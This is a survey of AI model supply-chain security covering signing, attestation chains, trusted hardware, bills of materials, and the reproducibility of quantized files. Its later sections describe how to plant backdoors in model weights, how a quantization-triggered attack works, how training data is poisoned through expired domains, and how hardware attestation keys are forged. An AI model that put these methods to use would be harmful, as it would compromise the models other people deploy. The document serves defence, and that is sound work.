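Signing depends on nobody being able to produce a valid signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave users a reason to question this. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government but did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

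They added that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also called the discovery valid but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

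Specialists have tried to work out which algorithms the discovery affects. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to adopt post-quantum cryptography faster and given them a list of older algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Valsorda notes that the list includes common 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256, but not the larger curve P-384 or RSA, another widely used method. Valsorda concludes that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security consultancy Latacora agrees in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026).

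Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without any new discovery. This ordinary explanation for Valsorda's main clue is a strong objection. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes broader advice from Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, but could not give details.

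Model signing could be affected because it often uses elliptic curves. Maruseac and colleagues do not tie OMS to one signature algorithm, but Gan and Ghodsi give ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, as an example of what Sigstore uses. OpenSSF's signing tool relies on Sigstore software whose 2025 releases created temporary keys on the P-256 curve.

If Valsorda is right and an attack becomes affordable, an attacker could calculate a publisher's private key from its public certificate and sign altered models without stealing anything. The temporary keys in keyless signing would be less useful to an attacker because their certificates expire quickly. An attacker would gain far more by forging the signatures of Sigstore's certificate authority and log, and could then create convincing certificates and log entries in anyone's name.

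The NSA's preferred replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard. Neither Maruseac and colleagues nor CoSAI mention ML-DSA or any other post-quantum signature method in their 2025 accounts of OMS. The format accepts several kinds of keys and certificates, so it might accommodate one. But the signing and checking programs would have to support it, and keyless signing would also require support from the certificate authority and the log. Where ML-DSA is not yet available, Valsorda suggests temporarily using P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA.

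Publishing new signatures would not protect programs that still accept the old ones. Hurst points out that if attackers can forge certificates from an old authority, every program that still trusts that authority is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. Even if a hub re-signed its whole catalogue with ML-DSA, an insurer whose software still accepted the old signatures could accept a forged model.

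Post-quantum methods can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that was not in use. Shortly before the December announcement, Anthropic published theoretical work on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Latacora explains that the improvement in that work appears only on problems much larger than those ML-DSA uses, and sees no reason to delay adopting the standard.

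CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the weaknesses break the affected algorithms or only make them less secure. Until they do, publishers cannot tell whether signatures on their existing models are at risk. An insurer that has already reviewed a model can rely less on signatures by pinning that version by its SHA-256 hashes. This would reveal a changed file even if an attacker had forged the signature, provided that SHA-256 is not among the unnamed algorithms. Public speculation has centred on RSA and elliptic curves rather than hashing.

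## Recording and checking every step of a pipeline

To see how a model was made, a user needs an attestation from every step of the pipeline, because a signature on the finished model does not show this. The user must also be able to connect the attestations. If each one lists the hashes of its step's input and output files, the user can match one step's output hashes to the next step's input hashes.

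### A chain of three attestations

Suppose the software firm's data team cleans ten thousand questions about insurance claims. The firm's training system fine-tunes the laboratory's base model on them, and the volunteer quantizes the result. With made-up hashes, their attestations would contain the following:

| Step | Signer | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Data team | Raw questions: 3a10 | Dataset: 52be |
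| Fine-tune | Training system | Dataset: 52be; base weights: 18c6 | Adapted weights: b771 |
| Quantize | Volunteer | Adapted weights: b771 | Quantized file: e40d |

The insurer starts from the file it is about to deploy. It computes the file's hash, e40d, and finds the volunteer's attestation, which lists that hash as its output. The same attestation lists b771 as its input, which leads to the training system's attestation and its two inputs. The insurer compares the hash of the base weights with the one the laboratory published, and traces the dataset back to the data team. At each step, it also checks the signature and whether the signer was supposed to perform that step.

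Now suppose someone replaces the cleaned dataset in the firm's storage the night before training with a copy that contains 300 wrong answers. The training system hashes the file it actually loads, so its attestation lists d09f instead of 52be. The insurer can trace the model back to the training step but no further, because the data team never signed an output with the hash d09f. The attacker can't forge the missing attestation without the data team's private key. The insurer also learns that the swap happened after the data team signed and before training began.

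If an attacker put wrong answers into the raw questions, the data team would clean and sign the poisoned data, and every hash would match. An attacker who controlled the training system could train on the data with hash d09f and write 52be in the attestation. Repeating the training would not expose the false record, since even two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that checking a model's hash does not show whether the model came from the procedure in its attestation.

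### in-toto and SLSA

Engineers already had tools for chains like this in ordinary software, including in-toto, an open-source framework. In-toto's *Getting started* explains that a project's owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps and the people or systems allowed to perform each one. Rules in the layout connect the steps. In the example, a rule would require the dataset entering fine-tuning to match the one that left cleaning. The checking program then confirms that the layout has not expired, that the right party signed each step and used the expected command, and that the files match.

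By default, in-toto allows any file that the layout does not forbid, so its instructions recommend ending most steps with a rule that forbids everything else. It also records only the files that somebody tells it to record. If the firm's training script read a second dataset from another folder, the attestation would not include that dataset.

Many other tools use in-toto's format for a single attestation. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a list of artifacts with their hashes, a label for the kind of claim, and the claim itself, such as a description of a training run or the result of a security scan. Programs match artifacts by hash alone, so renaming a file does not affect whether it matches. A statement may give several hashes of the same file, made with different methods, and one match is enough. A user who still accepts a broken hashing method could therefore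 accept the wrong file.

SLSA grades how far users can trust the system that writes the record. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it helps against | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | The build system writes a provenance record automatically | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version | Forge the record, which may have no signature |
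| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build | Tamper during the build, perhaps by reaching the signing key from a build step |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build | Exploit a flaw in the platform, or supply harmful inputs |

In 2023 Google proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as a build and the training data as a dependency. If somebody found a flaw in a training library, the records would show which models to retrain. Google argued that SLSA needed no special extension for machine learning, but wanted better ways to describe datasets and pretrained models. The ready-made platforms it suggested at the time were suitable only for training that did not need graphics processors or similar chips, which excluded most large models.

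Cesarano and Monperrus argue that neither SLSA nor in-toto can represent how models descend from one another, because a model can have several parents, its training is not repeatable, and the work spans several organisations. The first objection seems too strong, since an in-toto step can list any number of inputs. The third is more serious, because a layout needs an owner who decides who may carry out each step, and the laboratory, the firm and the volunteer have never spoken to each other. The insurer could write the layout itself, but it would have to know which training system and which volunteer to expect.

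### Atlas and trusted hardware

An attacker who controls the training system can falsify its attestation, so several projects have the hardware sign the attestation instead. A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that isolates a program and signs a statement of which code ran. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. For example, a cloud provider can own the machine while users rely on Intel's assurance about what happened inside.

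*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a design of this kind from Intel's research laboratory. A program called an attestation client runs beside each stage of the pipeline, on the machines of whichever company does the computing. Before a stage starts, the client has the stage's inputs verified and checks that the machine is running the expected software. The stage then runs inside the trusted execution environment. When it ends, the client hashes the outputs and signs an attestation with a key that the environment generated. The attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for the verified inputs, which links the records as well as the files.

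The client sends each attestation to a transparency log, which also holds the expected hashes of models, datasets and system software. A verification service checks an artifact in three stages. First, it confirms that the expected party signed the attestation and that the artifact's hash is correct. Then it checks the hardware's evidence that the step ran as planned. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as the user's policy requires. In the example, an attacker would now find it much harder to record a false dataset hash, because they would have to alter the client without changing the software measurements that the hardware signs.

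Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas with Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines, and tested it on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The other adapted search-ranking models built on base models of about two billion parameters. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, or at most about 13 hours to a week-long run. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

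These figures are preliminary and provide little evidence about training a large model from scratch, which takes thousands of graphics processors. The prototype relied on protection in conventional processors, and the researchers left training across several trusted environments for later work. They analyzed security by reasoning about the design and do not report any attempt to break the prototype.

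### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but the affected server chips always encrypt the same data at the same location to the same value, so an attacker watching the traffic can learn from repetitions. Battering RAM also interferes with the traffic to read and change protected memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked against servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked against the current type.

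Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted the key an Intel server uses to sign statements about which code it has run. Intel's own checks rated the server fully trustworthy at the time. With the key, they could sign any such statement, and they could also pass the checks for NVIDIA's protected graphics processors while running the work unprotected. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

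Intel and AMD do not dispute that the attacks work. Intel (2025) replied to the WireTap and Battering RAM researchers that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand physical attacks, and that it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice. It added that a stronger memory mode on some newer processors better protects against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope and that it plans no mitigation. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that trusted execution environments are supposed to guard against.

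Both positions make sense for different users. If the software firm rents a server from a large cloud company, an outside attacker would have to get past the company's physical security, and the insurer may trust the company not to attack its own machines. A firm that owns the server and has a reason to lie about its training data can open the case at any time. Atlas is supposed to protect against dishonest computing providers, but Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks. Their prototype also uses TDX, whose attestations Chuang and colleagues learned to forge. Atlas therefore offers the least assurance when the party under suspicion has physical access to the server.

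Chuang and colleagues don't expect a software update to solve this on current processors. They report that some services now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location they know. Intel similarly tells users to consider who physically controls a platform. The insurer would then be trusting the data centre's operator as well as the chip.

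Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, broke the protection on AMD servers and forged attestation reports using only software, with no physical access to the machine. The attack requires administrator rights, which a cloud provider has. AMD treats this as an ordinary flaw and, in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, promises firmware fixes for the affected products.

### Recording without trusted hardware

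*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by having a neutral platform do the training. An engineer uploads a dataset, a base model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the record. A firm wanting to lie about its dataset would have to break into the platform or persuade its operator to cheat. The researchers suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

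Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The restrictions on developers are a bigger drawback than this delay. The prototype supports only standard sorting and prediction tasks on images and tables, in one machine-learning framework, and its operators would have to vet any new method before anyone could use it. Few language-model developers would accept these limits today. A single key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge any of them. The platform checks that a dataset has a valid structure but not whether its contents are harmful, and Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in the right format would pass.

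*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain that runs from the training documents to each answer a deployed model gives. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, as an individual draft that expires on 2 October 2026. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it has no official status as a standard.

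The developer builds a Merkle tree from the training data, with one hash for each document, and could later use it to prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The attestation for quantization lists how far the compressed weights in each layer differ from the originals, and users would reject a file with unusually large differences. This check might expose a volunteer who replaced part of the model. It would not catch a model that somebody designed to misbehave after honest quantization, because the differences could be normal.

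At the end of the chain, the provider signs every answer together with the hash of the model that produced it, which Sharif hopes will stop providers from secretly substituting a cheaper model. But the provider controls the signing system and could attach the expensive model's hash to the cheaper model's answer unless trusted hardware prevented it. Some other fields contain claims without proof, such as that all the data is licensed or that screening found no poisoned documents. Signing these claims makes it clear who is responsible if they are false. The draft specifies ECDSA on the P-256 curve, which the December warnings put in doubt, and leaves post-quantum signatures to a future version.

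Sharif gives no test results, and the only evidence for the other two designs comes from their developers' prototypes. No trial has yet had several organisations maintain such a chain for months. Such a trial would show how often legitimate changes set off false alarms, whether engineers start to bypass the checks, and whether the records reveal attackers the designers did not anticipate.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

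An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, licences and software in an AI system. The insurer's copy might list the laboratory's base model and its version, the dataset of claims questions, the licences for both, the training library and the quantizer. It could also include known limitations and links to the original files.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a tool that writes these inventories for models on Hugging Face in CycloneDX, a common format for software inventories. The tool groups the fields into five categories: the minimum the format requires, information about the inventory itself, the model's identity and licence, documentation such as test results and ethical considerations, and links to outside sources. Much of this also appears in a model card, the page where a publisher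 describes a model for human readers, but the inventory puts it into fixed fields so that a program can search thousands of models at once.

Such a search would have helped in December 2023, when researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images and captions. Cesarano and Monperrus note that developers had used it for the image generator Stable Diffusion and many later models, which nobody could fully list. With complete inventories, a model hub could have found the models whose inventories listed LAION-5B, and then the models built on them.

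The tool that Erfan and colleagues describe builds an inventory from what publishers have already written, so it repeats their omissions and mistakes. AIBoMGen fills in its inventory while it trains the model and signs the result, which provides stronger evidence for the fields that the platform observes. Neither method can show where the firm got its questions before uploading them.

### Protecting the systems that write the records

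An attacker who controls a pipeline can make it sign false records, so the records are unreliable unless the pipeline has ordinary security. Isolating each build is the most direct protection. AIBoMGen runs each training job in a container, a closed-off environment for one program, with few privileges and a file system that the job cannot change. A malicious model file should then be unable to reach the signing key or the next customer's job. Isolation fails if the attacker escapes the container, and it does not protect against bad inputs, such as the wrong repository in the LiteLLM attack.

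The attacker used LiteLLM's master key more than four months after it was exposed. If the key had expired after a day, it would have been useless by then. Short-lived credentials give less protection against an intruder who still has access and can request new ones, or who uses them within hours, as the thieves who stole from LiteLLM's users did.

Pinning works for datasets as well as software. It keeps out later changes but not faults already in the approved version. Cesarano and Monperrus mention DVC and lakeFS, two programs that save a fixed snapshot of a dataset so that later training runs can refer to it. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the firm needs to pin the hash of what each address returned, in case a domain changes owners. Someone also has to keep reviewing updates.

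SLSA's *Tracks* describes a working draft of SLSA that would extend this care to every package a developer brings in from outside. At the lowest level, the developer keeps an inventory of these packages. At the middle level, every package has to come through a controlled route that verifies its identity, and at the highest level, nobody can bypass that route.

Separating duties means that no one can approve their own changes. An in-toto layout can enforce this by naming different signers for different steps, so that a corrupt member of the data team cannot also sign the training record. This protection fails if one account can turn off the rules, as the stolen owner's account could at LiteLLM. Anyone who can change the rules therefore needs at least as much supervision as the people who must follow them.

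Model formats other than pickle can also run code when a program loads them. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe how an attacker can hide code in a layer of a model saved with Keras, a popular machine-learning library. Safetensors prevents this by storing only numbers and simple descriptions. But it does not protect against a malicious script stored beside the weights, false instructions in a chat template, or a backdoor in the weights themselves.

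Scanners check for known malware and for software with published flaws. They take few resources to run on everything, but they miss threats that nobody has described yet, as Hugging Face's scanners did in several of the 2026 attacks. A scanner also adds software to the pipeline, often with access to valuable credentials. For example, AIBoMGen scans its containers with Trivy, which attackers used in March to steal LiteLLM's publishing token.

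These records and precautions protect the insurer only if something acts on them. Usually, an automatic check at deployment blocks a model from starting unless its hashes, signers and chain of attestations match what the insurer expects. This check would have stopped the swapped dataset in the three-step example, even if no employee had looked at the records. It must treat a missing attestation as a failure and, like a signature check, it must run again just before the model is loaded.

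If the check fails, it will most likely be because staff turned it off. Few publishers supply a full chain today, so a strict rule would reject most of the models an insurer might want. Its engineers would soon ask for exceptions, and an attacker needs only one that covers the malicious model. The insurer could begin by requiring a known signer and a pinned hash for every model, and demand full chains only from suppliers that can provide them.

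## Surveys of public repositories: what is signed, documented and rebuildable

The number of models an insurer could accept under such rules depends on what publishers sign and record. Several surveys of Hugging Face have measured this, and their percentages differ widely, partly because they count different sets of models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least 180 days old and held about 300 megabytes or more, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Any count of the whole hub therefore consists mostly of uploads that attracted little attention, and publishers of popular models may sign and record more.

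### Signed changes

Publishers on Hugging Face can use a personal key to sign their commits, which are the recorded changes to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories copied in August 2022, or 0.21%. Users could rarely rely on domain verification instead, because only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had proved to Hugging Face that they controlled the web domain they claimed.

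A later survey, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), examined about 100,000 model repositories with at least five commits each. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million commits from 2023, or 0.06%, and Hugging Face marked only 296 of these signatures as valid. It does not publish its users' keys, so the researchers could not find out what was wrong with the others. Jiang and colleagues counted repositories with any signed commit, while Schorlemmer and colleagues counted individual commits, so the two surveys don't show a decline.

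Both surveys predate the OMS format for signing a whole model, so they can't show how many publishers have adopted it since 2025. A signed commit is weaker evidence than a signed model because it authenticates only one change, and the same repository may contain unsigned changes before and after it.

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three repositories of ordinary software to learn what makes people sign. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of the files uploaded there in 2023 had one. The rate was 1.0% on Docker Hub, which distributes packaged applications, and 0.2% on PyPI. Signing on PyPI fell after its operators made the feature less prominent in 2018, but famous attacks, such as the 2020 compromise of the software company SolarWinds, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the four repositories.

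This comparison assumes that people who publish Java packages and those who publish models would otherwise behave alike, which is doubtful. Still, the gap between Maven Central and the other repositories is so large that Maven's signing requirement is the most likely explanation. Even with this requirement, only 72.9% of Maven's signatures were valid, mainly because public keys had expired or were missing. On Docker Hub, where a built-in tool does the signing, every signature was valid. These results support the kind of automatic signing that Google tried on Kaggle, at least for getting more models signed correctly.

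Automatic signing can also make adoption look higher than it is. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, searched 5.87 billion commits to public software projects and found signatures on 17.6%. But only 0.74% of authors had signed with what appeared to be a personal key. About half had only signatures that a platform such as GitHub adds with its own key, for example when somebody edits a file on its website. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on a third of 869,437 commits, but on only 9.65% of the 399,520 that people had pushed themselves.

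### Declared datasets and base models

Hugging Face also has fields where publishers can name a model's training datasets and the base model it came from. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected these fields for all 1,922,385 models on the hub on 8 August 2025. Publishers had named a training dataset for only 136,890 models (7.1%) and a base model for 29.6%.

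The figure for base models is hard to judge, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to declare. But every trained model had training data, so the 7.1% shows a gap in what programs can search. Some of the other publishers may have described their data in prose, or may not have known what data a model was trained on if they had only adapted it.

If investigators found another dataset as harmful as LAION-5B, a search of the dataset field would miss every model whose publisher had left that field blank. Even a completed field may not identify the dataset. In a subset of models with at least one like and their ancestors, Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset names but could match only 10,193 to datasets on Hugging Face, leaving almost a fifth unidentified.

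Repositories likewise often name a licence without including the text it requires. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models and 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which let people reuse the work if they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the models and 2.3% of the datasets included both, compared with 74.2% of 16,408 GitHub applications that used them. The study's search found about 94% of the licence text that a full scan would, so missed files cannot explain the gap.

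Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the platforms encourage this. Hugging Face asks publishers to choose a licence label, whereas the custom on GitHub is to add a licence file. If they are right, adding a required field to the upload form might improve provenance records more than asking publishers to write better documentation.

### Scores for AI bills of materials

Erfan and colleagues generated a bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, a threshold that excludes most of the neglected uploads. They scored each bill out of 100 with the same tool, which calculates the share of expected fields present in each category, weights the categories differently, and deducts up to about a quarter for missing important fields.

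| Category | Maximum points | Average completeness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | Format version, serial number |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | Supplier, main purpose |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.8% | Name, version, licence |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | Datasets, limitations, safety risks |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | Source code, research paper |

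The average total was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These totals overstate how well publishers document their models. The tool itself fills in the required fields, which supply 20 of the roughly 57 points the average model earned before deductions. It also credited nearly every inventory with a description, although only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

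Other scores may understate what publishers documented. No inventory contained a statement of intended use, but such statements are a standard part of model cards. It is unlikely that all 97,940 models lacked one, so the tool probably failed to extract them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear, so the 19.5% score for model cards is a poor measure of what publishers wrote.

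The fields that the tool found in only some models are more informative. It found a licence for 73.1%, training datasets for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and an assessment of safety risks for 9.8%. The figure for datasets is more than five times the one Jewitt and colleagues found across the whole hub. The two teams used different methods at different dates, but the gap is probably mainly because models people download are better documented. An older analysis of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training datasets, which is between the other two figures.

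Wu and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared models by monthly downloads. The median documentation length was 451 words for the top tenth and 234 for the bottom four-fifths. An insurer that chooses a well-known model can therefore expect more information than the hub-wide figures suggest, though none of the survey teams checked whether it was true.

### Why the quantized file needs its own check

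Many of the highest-scoring inventories describe quantized models in the GGUF format. A good score does not help a user confirm that such a file was made from the original model without tampering. To confirm that, someone has to quantize the signed weights again and get an identical file, because the laboratory signs only the full-precision weights and the volunteer who quantized them signs only the quantized file.

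Debian's developers test whether their packages have reproducible builds by building each one twice under deliberately different conditions and comparing the results. Many of the differences come from incidental details, such as the time of the build or the name of a folder, which the developers can standardise or remove. They record any other conditions that affect the result so that other people can recreate them.

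To quantize a model again, a checker needs its full-precision weights, tokenizer and chat template, and the precision chosen for each part. If the publisher used an importance matrix, a file of statistics indicating which weights matter most, the checker needs that too. The checker must also know which version of the quantizer the publisher used and how it was compiled from source code. Liu and Tsai note that Sharif's draft standard would record the quantizer's hash. The hash identifies the program, but someone with a different type of processor could not use it to work out how to build an equivalent.

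In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained a GGUF weight file. They read the technical information at the start of one file from each and searched all the model cards for further details. None of the 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild the file bit for bit. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, a popular program for quantizing and running models. None named the compiler, the type of processor or the relevant floating-point setting.

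Part of this result was inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the quantizer's build conditions. The search of the model cards is better evidence of what publishers do, since they could have recorded these details there. It is also unclear whether the missing details matter for 44 of the files.

### Not recorded and not reproducible

A file with incomplete records may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai could obtain the full-precision weights and any importance matrix for 148 of the 198 repositories. This is an upper estimate because it sometimes counts the weights of a base model where the publisher had quantized a fine-tuned version. When they counted only repositories that included a full-precision GGUF file, the number fell to 111.

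They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all from one publisher. The publisher disclosed more than most, providing the full-precision weights and importance matrix and naming the llama.cpp release, but following the model cards reproduced only one file. Two missing settings explained most of the failures.

A label such as "Q4_K_M" means roughly 4 bits per weight, but the publisher had stored some parts of the model more precisely than the standard recipe does. The smallest model has 335 tables of weights, and the standard recipe reproduced 260 of them on an x86 processor, the type in most servers. The publisher's actual recipe, which Liu and Tsai could read from the finished file, reproduced all 335. They also tried all 23 quantized versions of this model that the publisher offered, and reproduced every one with the full recipes but none from the labels alone.

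The other missing setting was floating-point contraction, which controls how the quantizer rounds some calculations. With both settings correct, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files on x86 and five on arm64, the type of processor in recent Apple computers.

| Model | 4-bit file rebuilt exactly on | 8-bit file rebuilt exactly on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | x86 and arm64 | x86 only |
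| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | x86 and arm64 | x86 only |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | x86 and arm64 | x86 and arm64 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Neither | x86 and arm64 |

The two files that failed only on arm64 differed in blocks of weights that were all zero. The processors had stored the same numbers as different bytes, so the models would behave identically but their hashes would not match. The file that failed on both came from an older llama.cpp release, which was tailored during compilation to the processor of the computer compiling it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and none matched more than 170 of the file's 339 tables. Presumably another combination of compiler and processor produced the published file.

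The survey's result of 0 out of 198 therefore reflects incomplete records, since a checker willing to guess the missing conditions could rebuild at least three of the files, the 4-bit Qwen3.5 versions. Nobody knows how many of the others could be rebuilt. Liu and Tsai's result of seven out of eight is not a fair estimate for the hub because they chose unusually well-documented repositories.

The importance matrix is harder to recover. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai had the text the publisher had used to calculate the matrix, and they reran the calculation with the same release. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but quantizing with the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix itself, with its hash, and not just a description of how they made it.

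### How rounding changes the file

A computer stores most numbers with limited precision, so it has to round. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds this to 5.61 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it does both steps together and rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Combining the steps this way is called contraction, and both methods are legitimate.

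Real computers keep many more digits, but quantization can magnify a tiny rounding difference. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, to be multiplied by a scale shared by the block. It tries several scales and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and therefore which numbers it stores for the block.

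Liu and Tsai quantized one 1.5-billion-parameter model in four formats on both types of processor. With the usual settings, three of the four files differed between processors, but all four matched when the researchers turned contraction off. In the 4-bit version, contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights, with no measurable effect on how well the model predicted text.

The difference matters when checking for tampering, because a rebuild can produce a different hash even if nobody has tampered with the model. A checker could accept files that differ only slightly, so Liu and Tsai tested whether tampering would still be detectable. Raising or lowering one stored number by a single step usually changed the weight about 20 times as much as a rounding difference did. But a checker who didn't know how the publisher had compiled the quantizer had to allow for several kinds of legitimate variation.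 With that allowance, about two million single-step changes scattered at random through the model could go undetected.

A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly changing the weights for a single word, and all the changes were small enough to pass their statistical tests. The same method failed to alter the model's answer to "two plus two equals", so it doesn't give an attacker complete control. But the successful attack shows that approximate matching is unsafe, and Liu and Tsai recommend relying on exact rebuilds.

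Turning contraction off by default would make new files much easier to rebuild exactly. A proposal to do this in llama.cpp was still waiting for approval in September 2026. Liu and Tsai also want whoever quantizes a model to sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Independent volunteers could then rebuild the file and publish signed results in a transparency log, so the insurer would not have to repeat the work. One honest volunteer who followed the list correctly would be enough to expose a file that was not made from the listed inputs and settings, provided the settings allow only one correct result.

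### Spot-checking part of a file

An insurer that wanted to check the file itself could save time by rebuilding only a random sample of blocks. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of a file's 1,000 blocks. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing the altered blocks, so the chance that 300 checks all miss them is about 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 95%.

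In this calculation, the insurer can pick the same block twice. If it never repeats a block, 300 checks succeed about 97% of the time, and 258 are enough for a 95% chance of success.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many blocks the attacker changed. If 100 of the 1,000 blocks were altered, about 30 checks would give the insurer a 95% chance of finding one. If only one block was altered, the insurer would need 950 checks, which is almost as much work as rebuilding the whole file. When more than one or two blocks were altered, but still a small fraction of the file, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three times the total number of blocks divided by the number altered.

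Liu and Tsai apply this to a model with seven billion parameters, which has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker altered 100 blocks, checking about 810,000, or 3% of the file, would be enough. But the insurer would also need the original weights for every block it checked. If the laboratory had signed a single hash of the full-precision file, the insurer would have to download all 14 gigabytes to confirm that those weights were genuine. Spot-checking therefore saves little against attacks that change very few weights, such as the one that altered the weights for a single word.

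### Exact copies of malicious weights

A successful rebuild shows that the stated inputs produce the volunteer's file, so the volunteer did not secretly alter it during quantization. It provides no evidence that the inputs were safe. If the laboratory's weights contain a backdoor that survives quantization, the rebuilt file will contain it too.

The same is true of weights designed to misbehave only after quantization. *Mind the Gap*, which Liu and Tsai cite, described such an attack on GGUF models in 2025. Liu and Tsai ran its published code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but a successful one would pass their check. The insurer would have to test the quantized model's behaviour, since tests of the original could miss the problem.

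## Experiments on poisoned training data and what data records can catch

The easiest way for an outsider to plant a backdoor in a lab's model is through the training data, because much of it comes from web pages that anyone can edit or buy. Researchers have tested whether an attacker could get poisoned material into a training set, how much of it would be needed to create a backdoor, and whether filters would remove it before training.

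### Data that changes after the curator has seen it

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. Whoever owns a domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

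The researchers bought a few such domains, returned an error message instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy misclassified the target picture in 60% of trials. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

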